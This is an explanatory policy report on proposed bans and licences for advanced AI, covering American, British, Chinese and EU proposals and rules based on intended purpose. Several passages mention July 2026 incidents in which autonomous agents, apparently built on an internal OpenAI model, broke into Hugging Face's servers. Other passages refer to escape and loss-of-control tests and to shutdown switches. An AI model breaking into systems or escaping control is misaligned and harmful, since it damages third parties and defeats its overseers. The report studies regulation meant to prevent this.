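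The second reading, at which MPs first debate and vote on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November 2026. In late October, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed the bill 12th of 28. A Friday sitting lasts five hours, and the first one or two bills often fill it. The clerk then reads out the remaining titles, and any MP can block a bill by shouting "Object". On one such Friday in 2025, an objection pushed the Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill back to September, according to Westminster Brief. A bill with the same title was 25th on the list for 13 November.

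There is no known report of a debate or vote on Sobel's bill that day. It very probably got neither, because 11 bills were ahead of it and the government opposed it. Sobel can name another Friday for the bill, but it will normally lapse when the parliamentary session ends.

### Beyond Britain and the United States

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the two best-documented national bills to ban superintelligence, one British and one American. ControlAI had a full draft of the British bill by May, and Sanders and Casar announced the American one in September with a quite different definition, so neither looks like a copy of the other. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but Pinsent Masons' report of this doesn't name the countries.

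Burnham hopes G20 members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. Their response may show whether other governments want binding limits. The United States is a member, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

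## How would a licence to develop advanced AI work?

Under a licensing scheme, a company that wanted to build a sufficiently powerful AI system would apply to a regulator, submit evidence, let outsiders test the system and wait for a decision. The regulator could refuse, attach conditions, or revoke the licence later. Neither the United States, the European Union nor China requires a licence to train a model, though China comes close to requiring one for public release. Most of the American bills on AI safety would give the government information about models, and sometimes the power to halt them in an emergency, but would not create a licensing scheme because the government could not withhold permission.

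### Permission to train, to release or to operate

A company would need a training licence before it starts training a model. This is the only kind of model licence that would cover a system the developer never intends to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using only the applicant's plan. The plan would describe the amount of computation the company intends to use, its security measures, the tests it will run during training and the results that would make it stop.

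A licence to release comes later, when there is a finished model to test. Regulators then have much better evidence, but the developer may already have used the model internally for months, and thieves may have copied it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require approval at both stages once its pause ended. Sanders's data-centre bill is less demanding. Its moratorium would last until there were laws that, among other things, required the government to review and approve AI products before release, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

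A licence to operate covers the company, much as a charter covers a bank. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, outlined such a scheme on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

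A charter lets a regulator set rules for how a company is run, which tests of its models could not enforce. Jayapal would require a chief safety officer who reports to the board, and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Because a company could train many generations of models in ten years, she would also require federal approval before the release of each high-risk system. Her framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions would need a second charter.

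### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman put licensing on the political agenda on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. He did not want the rules to slow down start-ups or open-source developers.

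That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Democrat and Republican, published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Such thresholds become outdated quickly, and one set at GPT-4's level would now cover a great many models.

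The most detailed early analysis came from Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. It recommends safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are doing, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one of the stronger options. A regulator needs the standards and the information from companies before it can license anything, because it can't fairly refuse an applicant without them.

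### From application to withdrawal

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which covers most of the steps of a licence application.

A licensing scheme first needs a trigger, a rule for which systems require a licence. S. 2938 would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The ten thousand chips that could reach the EU's figure in a month would need more than nine months to reach this one. Altman thought compute would be the easiest trigger to use but preferred one based on abilities. Abilities are closer to what people fear, but a regulator can't test them until a model exists. A scheme could use both, requiring developers to apply if they exceed a compute threshold and then using tests of ability to set how strict the regulator should be.

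Next, the developer submits its evidence. Under S. 2938, it would have to give the Department of Energy whatever the department asked for, including code, training data, details of the architecture and the model's weights, according to *S. 2938*, a summary by the bill tracker Legisletter. The weights are the parameters produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Officials could therefore test the model without relying on the company. But one government department would then hold copies of the country's most valuable models, which would make it a target for foreign spies.

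The department would then run the tests, some of them classified. It would try to bypass the model's restrictions with techniques at least as good as real attackers use, and bring in third parties for some assessments. Jayapal would require developers to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities. Isolation matters because, as the summer's incidents showed, a test can do damage if it is accidentally connected to the internet.

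The hardest part of designing a licence is choosing the standard a model must meet. A regulator could refuse any model with a forbidden ability, cap the probability of disaster, or weigh the risks against the benefits. These standards can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass if the regulator weighed risks against benefits. But if the regulator capped the chance of disaster at one in a million, the model would fail, because its risk is 1,000 times the limit. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence, so the decision would depend heavily on whether the developer had to prove the model safe or the regulator had to prove it dangerous.

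S. 2938 does not set a standard that models must pass, at least according to Legisletter's summary. As under a licensing law, a developer could not release a model without taking part in the testing programme and handing over the materials, but a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model even if its test results were terrible. The bill could lead to full licensing, because the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days that included recommendations on standards or licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

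A regulator that approved a model would usually attach conditions, such as limits on who could use it, protection of its weights, or a new application after major changes. Jayapal would make executives certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Conditions on changes need especially careful drafting because developers update their models often. Requiring approval for every update would delay safety fixes, but without any such requirement a developer could get a licence for a modest model and then train it into a much stronger one.

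If a model runs on its developer's own servers, withdrawing its licence is technically simple because the developer can turn the model off. But hospitals and businesses may depend on it by then, so a regulator also needs milder options, such as suspending one feature. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create some of these powers without requiring a licence. According to Steptoe, the bill would require companies to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order action in proportion to an incident. Jayapal proposes letting federal inspectors trigger a shutdown directly.

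Penalties must be large enough that developers would rather wait for permission than go ahead without it. A developer that broke S. 2938 would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That could destroy a start-up, but a company that spent $10 billion a year on AI might accept it to gain a year's lead. A court could set a higher penalty. The bill also tells the department to prepare options that include nationalisation, so the government could go much further in extreme cases.

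### Aguirre's five tiers

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a more graduated scheme in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks a system that is strong in only one of them is usually manageable, and that the danger comes from combining all three. The requirements therefore become stricter with each property a system has.

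| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus controllability and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
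| Also above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second when running | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

A safety case is a structured argument, written by the applicant and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and railway regulators have long relied on safety cases.

The scheme would place little or no restriction on many useful AI systems. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may do so better than any biologist, but it is neither general nor autonomous, so at most it would need approval for deployment. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for long periods without supervision, and their underlying model was general and very capable, so OpenAI would probably have needed approval before training it.

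The word "strong" is the weak point, because autonomy is a matter of degree and developers can add it after training by connecting a model to tools and letting it run for longer. A company could register a system as strong in two properties and add the third a month later. The regulator would have to classify models by what someone could readily turn them into, which is harder to judge than what they do when tested.

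### China's approval before public release

China has gone further in practice than any of these American proposals. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. It is formally only a filing, but officials also test the models, and companies normally wait until their filing is accepted before they launch. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

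The tests are unusually specific. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, required companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 questions. It also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

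Most of those risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a superintelligence and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. China's experience is good evidence that a state can require hundreds of services to get approval before release without stopping its AI industry, but much weaker evidence that officials can judge whether a model might escape human control.

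### American rules that stop short of a licence

A licensing requirement makes a company wait until the government approves. No American law on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, does this, so a company can go ahead if the government does nothing.

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These compliance audits check whether a company has done what it promised or what the law requires. None of the three states requires companies to get approval before training or releasing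 a model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a similar system nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which closely resembles a licence requirement. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the official who receives it, a new under secretary of commerce, no power to reject it on safety grounds. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day.

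The bill would license the organisations that assess AI models, not the developers. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would report at least every six months on whether the benefits of the company's models outweighed their catastrophic risks. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. But developers would choose their own verifiers and might prefer a lenient one. The threat of revocation is a limited remedy, because a verifier's failures might be discovered only after a catastrophe.

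The government would have an emergency power to suspend a model, even before its release. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. If the company challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A licence would instead put the burden of proof on the developer.

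Two details of the FRONTIER Act's triggers are worrying. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it as training became more efficient. And a company counts as large only if it has both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory that spent billions on building a superintelligence and sold nothing would escape the audits, the registration and the verifiers. This could happen, because Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would release no product before its first superintelligence. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had set the revenue bar for large developers at $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's lower bar covers more companies but still leaves out those that sell nothing.

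Anthropic's draft bill would make it even harder to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could do so only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval is a good safeguard against a president who wants to punish a company, but gathering enough evidence to convince the judge could take too long to prevent the harm.

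Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models' hacking abilities make them "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

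Nothing in the frontier models section of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing new models, according to the order's text. Officials therefore can't use that section to build a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as "stopping short of" formal licensing. The Standard described it more broadly, as ruling out mandatory licensing before release. Congress could still create a licence by statute, although Trump could veto it.

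Lawmakers are already revising the options for the next Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. It would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have stopped them from imposing new duties in the same areas (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That comes closer to licensing, but the government would still have to act to stop a model. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, finds support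 in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives call for regulation because it would create a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Altman's testimony made this suspicion easy to believe, since he led the company that was then furthest ahead. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions in sales. It also tends to help write the standards, which may then favour its own methods.

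Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. At $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of 10^26 operations on those ten thousand chips would cost about $140 million. A company with that budget could also afford an application costing a few million. But while a newcomer waits six months for its first licence, it earns nothing from its model, and an established rival goes on selling its licensed models. Strict deadlines for the regulator would help newcomers more than lower fees would.

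The largest companies' recent behaviour also counts against the objection. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, and Anthropic's draft contains no licence. If licensing mainly protected large companies, they would probably still be asking for it. But they may prefer disclosure and audit rules, which also cost large companies a smaller share of their sales than they cost small ones.

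The design of a licence matters more than the principle of licensing. Exempting companies with low revenue protects small firms, but it also exempts a rich laboratory with no products, so compute is a better basis for deciding who needs a licence. Jayapal combines licensing with measures against monopoly, such as forbidding a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But under her proposal the largest applicants would need a vote in Congress, which would favour companies with many lobbyists.

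### Can a licence accommodate openly released models?

Most of the steps above stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as some do. The developer can no longer monitor users, limit what they do or switch the model off, and a regulator that withdraws the licence can't recall the copies. Users can also remove safeguards with a little fine-tuning. A developer held responsible for every modified copy could never safely publish a model's weights.

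Critics see this as a reason not to license at all, because open models let outsiders study how AI works, keep prices down and reduce dependence on a few companies. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring the risks. But it was assessing the models of that year, and the case for waiting weakens as open models get better at hacking.

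A licence can accommodate open models if the regulator treats publishing a model's weights as a separate, irreversible decision. Models below the threshold would need no permission. For models above it, the regulator would test the weights assuming someone will remove the safeguards, and would set a higher standard than for models that stay on their developers' servers. S. 2938 takes a step in this direction by counting open-source release as deployment. China's rules have not stopped DeepSeek and Alibaba from publishing the weights of leading models, but those rules target services for the Chinese public and do little about copies run elsewhere.

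The critics are largely right about how licensing would affect the most capable models. Under Aguirre's scheme, a system strong in all three properties could get a licence only if its weights stayed private. He would require a shutdown switch that nobody can remove, and no developer can guarantee that for a model running on someone else's computer.

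## Can rules based on intended purpose replace licensing of general models?

General-purpose models have no single purpose to declare. Some people conclude that regulation should cover only how the models are used, while others conclude that developers should build only systems whose purpose is narrow enough to test. Neither policy could replace a training licence, because a developer declares a purpose when it puts a system on the market, and a model can do harm before then.

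### How intended purpose works for a medical device

Under product-safety law, a manufacturer declares what its product is for, and regulators judge the product against that declaration. For a medical device in Europe, the intended purpose is the use stated on the label, in the instructions and in the advertising, so a company can't advertise a use it rules out in the manual. American regulators call this the intended use.

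One example is IDx-DR, an AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Its declared use is limited to detecting more than mild disease in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using pictures taken with one particular camera. Doctors are not supposed to use it on pregnant women, whose disease can progress very quickly, or on people who have had certain eye treatments.

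This declaration determined what evidence the company needed. The company tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared the results with those of expert graders. The system detected the disease in about 87 per cent of the patients who had it and cleared about 90 per cent of those who did not. If clinics screened 1,000 people, 200 of whom had the disease, the system would miss about 26 cases and send about 80 people without the disease to a specialist. Patients with a negative result are told to come back in a year, so the regulator could also estimate how much harm a missed case would do.

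Using or selling the device for another purpose shifts responsibility away from the manufacturer. A doctor who screened a pregnant woman with it would have to justify that decision without evidence from the trial. Under European law, a company that resold a device like this one for detecting glaucoma would take on the manufacturer's duties and need its own evidence. But the original manufacturer can still be responsible for some misuse. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) explains that under European product-safety rules the authorities could recall an AI system that is unreasonably risky in "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use, even if the manufacturer intended a different use.

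### Why the same steps fail for a chatbot

The developer of a general chatbot would also have to start by declaring a use, and an honest declaration would be something like "answers questions and helps with tasks". That covers almost any use, so nobody could work out from it what evidence to collect. It would include explaining a contract, checking homework and talking to a suicidal teenager, and each of these would need its own test and its own experts to mark the answers.

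The number of tests soon becomes unmanageable. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed a checklist for assessing AI systems that includes 17 areas of application, eight kinds of people involved and 19 protected characteristics, such as age and disability. Combining just these three lists gives 2,584 situations, even with medicine counted as a single area. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) concluded that the number of applications had made it "intractable" to evaluate the safety of general models.

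Running more tests gives a reliable limit on a system's failure rate only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. In that case, if the system passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so 3,000 passes suggest a rate below one in 1,000. Eye clinics can supply a fair sample. A chatbot company can take one from past conversations, but it won't include uses that people invent later, or the unusual requests that attackers choose because they make the system fail.

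Shifting responsibility to users who go outside the declared use also fails. If the declared use covers everything, no user can go outside it. The developer could exclude medical questions in its terms of service, but it knows that people will still ask about their symptoms. A hospital that builds an emergency triage tool on top of the model can reasonably take responsibility for that tool, but it can't inspect the model's training data or correct a fault in the model itself.

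### How the EU came to regulate models as well as uses

The European Commission followed the product-safety approach when it proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. As *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes the proposal, the requirements for a system increased with the risk of its use, and its intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk. High-risk systems were either safety components in products that already needed an outside assessment or systems for listed sensitive uses.

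General-purpose models did not fit either group. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, a 2023 paper by Boine and Rolnick, compares including them to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Commission's draft effectively exempted a developer from the high-risk duties if its system had no predetermined use, unless the developer itself adapted the system for a high-risk use. A small firm that used a large company's model to screen job applicants would therefore have carried nearly all the legal burden. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew attention to this exemption. In NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, pointed out that the exemption would also have covered many older kinds of AI without a particular purpose.

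The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed some duties for developers of general-purpose AI in 2022 and left the details to the Commission. A developer could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. In April 2023, AI Now, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and other researchers criticized this exception in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. They compared it to online privacy notices, which usually fail to inform anyone, and warned that the exception would leave all the liability with companies that could not examine the model.

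The European Parliament then proposed a separate category for foundation models, another name for large general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November 2023, arguing that the risks came from applications, not the technology. They wanted the models' developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. They mostly lost that argument. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the high-risk rules for AI systems but adds rules for the models underlying them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out this distinction between systems and models.

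The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many distinct tasks competently. That definition is hard to apply with confidence, so the Commission's guidelines add a rough test. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the test as more than 10^23 operations in training and an ability to generate language. Ten thousand of the chips described earlier would perform that many operations in about seven hours. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

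Above the 10^25 threshold, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), the extra duties include risk assessments and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). None of these duties depends on a declared purpose. The EU built its law around intended purpose but still found it needed separate rules for general models.

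### What applies in December 2026

Most of the Act's high-risk rules, which are its main rules based on intended purpose, do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

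| Part of the Act | Based on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly | Use or effect | Enforced since August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | What the system generates | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to identify chatbots and label deepfakes | Use | Applies since August 2026 |
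| High-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants | Intended purpose | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| General-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Generality, ability and training compute | Enforced since August 2026 |

For models with systemic risk, the duties cover dangers that no provider would declare as a purpose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among them. The Commission's powers fall short of licensing, but according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

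Enforcement is still at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests were about safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

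*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the EU to check claims about computing and test results. A regulator that can't check those claims has to take companies at their word, as does one that accepts any declared purpose.

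### The argument against building unscoped systems

Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the difficulty of testing general systems is a reason not to build them. They argue in a 2024 article that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Their reason, quoted in Jaiswal's summary of the article, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), is that nobody can design tests to determine what such a system "should and should not be used for". Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks instead.

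Much of the article traces the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement through a group of ideologies it calls the TESCREAL bundle. The argument about testing does not depend on this history. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, for treating ideas about it as more uniform than they are. This criticism matters for the testing argument because some systems with very general abilities have fairly definite jobs. A coding agent, for example, has to produce software that works, and engineers know a lot about testing software.

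Their conclusion is also too strong in one respect, because a regulator can test a model for particular dangers without knowing all its uses. For example, it can check whether the model can break into a server or help someone design a pathogen. But a model that passes these tests may still be unsafe, because it may have dangers that nobody thought to test for.

Khlaaf draws a milder conclusion from safety engineering. She recommends that developers define an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so engineers assess each set of conditions separately. She also notes that aviation regulators certify particular designs and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

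Khlaaf argues that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A company could then sell the model for an assessed use without first proving it safe for every conceivable task. But she warns that defining the domain is not enough. Engineers can't yet measure a learned system's failure rate as they can a valve's, and many of their usual methods for checking software don't work on learned systems. A system can also cause harm while doing exactly what its designer specified.

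Khlaaf has since applied this reasoning to military AI. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she co-wrote, favours judging such systems against a "scoped and falsifiable claim" and criticises policies that rely on compute thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf (2025) argues that foundation models must meet the same standards as other defence systems. She has also called commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

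*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron", but it gives practical advice only for settings where failure could kill people. It suggests that in many of those settings, the logical choice may be a simpler system that engineers can analyse. This advice is much easier to follow than a rule against general models everywhere. For example, a hospital can use a narrow device to read scans and still let its staff draft letters with a chatbot.

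A narrow purpose makes a system easier to test, but the declared purpose may itself be dangerous if someone misuses the system. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, has a far more definite purpose than a chatbot, but it could make biological weapons easier to develop. A regulator could test whether ESM3 designs proteins well, but the test would not show who will use them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the model appears to escape the AI Act's systemic-risk duties because of ambiguities in the law and the Commission's narrow guidelines.

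The scoping argument is also a problem for licensing. Aguirre's scheme relies on safety cases, but a safety case applies to "a given operational context", according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), and a general model has no single context. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026), a charity that funds engineering safety research, says nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A licensing authority could make its task manageable by listing unacceptable harms instead of uses, as Tegmark proposed. Its approval would then mean that a model is unlikely to cause those harms, not that it is safe in general.

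### Two policies with the same slogan

Regulating AI by its purpose can mean two nearly opposite policies. A use-only rule would let developers build and release general models freely, and would apply only when somebody used one for something risky. A declared-purpose rule would forbid release until a developer had named a use specific enough to test, so a general chatbot, which needs no permission under the use-only rule, probably couldn't be sold.

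Companies and governments have mostly supported the use-only approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed it at the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Altman asked for licensing. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, compares a model to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender or a guided bomb. He thinks the law should regulate the blender and the bomb, not the motor. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point when he vetoed a safety bill for the largest models in 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he signed a transparency law for large developers a year later, so he did not oppose every rule for models.

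Rules based on intended purpose have advantages. Laws against fraud, discrimination and medical negligence already apply to what people do, whichever model they use. Researchers can experiment without asking permission, and authorities can concentrate on uses that might hurt people.

Ng's comparison is misleading, though, because turning a blender into a bomb takes an engineer, while misusing a general model may take only a different request. The 2023 brief also argued that some faults are present in a model however it is used. Its examples included hateful text and private information, such as phone numbers and medical documents, memorised from training data. A company that builds on the model usually can't fix these faults. Gebru signed the brief, and according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 institutions and individuals joined its authors.

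Others have reached similar conclusions out of concern for safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation argues that safe use also requires safe creation. In *We have no Science of safe AI*, the Centre for Future Generations calls for safety standards based on what a system can do, not on specific uses. The events of July 2026 support both positions. No user chose to attack Hugging Face, so a law against misuse would have been hard to apply to anyone.

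The declared-purpose rule has far fewer supporters, and none of the American or British bills described above contains one. Gebru and Torres come closest to proposing one, but they only urge researchers to change what they work on. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025) likewise asks research communities to give up AGI as their main goal, which would not require forbidding anyone to build it. Khlaaf wants an assessment for each use, which could easily be made a condition of sale, but she does not propose a ban on general models.

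### Would a declared-purpose rule work?

A company's obvious response would be to declare a very broad purpose. The table shows how the rule might apply to four declarations, from narrowest to broadest.

| Declared purpose | Can a regulator test it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect diabetic retinopathy in adults with no earlier diagnosis | Yes, in a clinical trial | On sale if it passes |
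| Answer a bank's customers' questions about their accounts | Mostly, because the topics and the serious errors are limited | On sale if it reliably refuses other requests |
| Help office workers to write, analyse data and program | Only by sampling a small part of the work | Depends on how strict the regulator is |
| Answer any question | No | Not on sale |

The office assistant is the most important case. If the regulator accepted this declaration, almost every chatbot could stay on the market by calling itself an office assistant, but rejecting it would take away products that many people use every day. A partial solution from product-safety law is to require evidence for the whole declared use. A developer that included programming in its declaration would then have to show that its system would not write malicious code, so broad declarations would at least be harder to justify.

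A developer could also declare hundreds of narrow purposes and sell a separate product for each, all running on the same model. Every product might pass its test, but the limits would be in the instructions and filters around the model. Determined users often get past these, and a thief who stole the weights would have all the model's abilities. The regulator could require the model itself to lack the other skills, so the developer would have to train a smaller one on narrower data. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests in *An end to end view of AI safety* that narrow AI and small models may be easier to assess. Companies would resist, because training one model and adapting it to many jobs is what makes general models so profitable.

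Harm during training or internal use is a more serious problem, because a rule based on declared purpose, like a release licence, would not have covered the internal model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a product goes on the market, but its systemic-risk duties cover risks from a model's development. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. It is much less clear whether these duties cover a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but a company may discover that its model affects those rights only after it has done harm, such as breaking into someone's server.

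Legislators could require developers to declare a purpose before any large training run. But a laboratory could truthfully declare that its model is for automating AI research. That purpose is specific, and a regulator could test how well the model achieves it, but both the Sanders bill and ControlAI's draft would forbid it. The regulator would therefore have to decide whether a purpose was acceptable as well as clear, and would need the power to stop the training if it was not, which would make the requirement a training licence.

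## Is a prohibition or a licence the better restraint?

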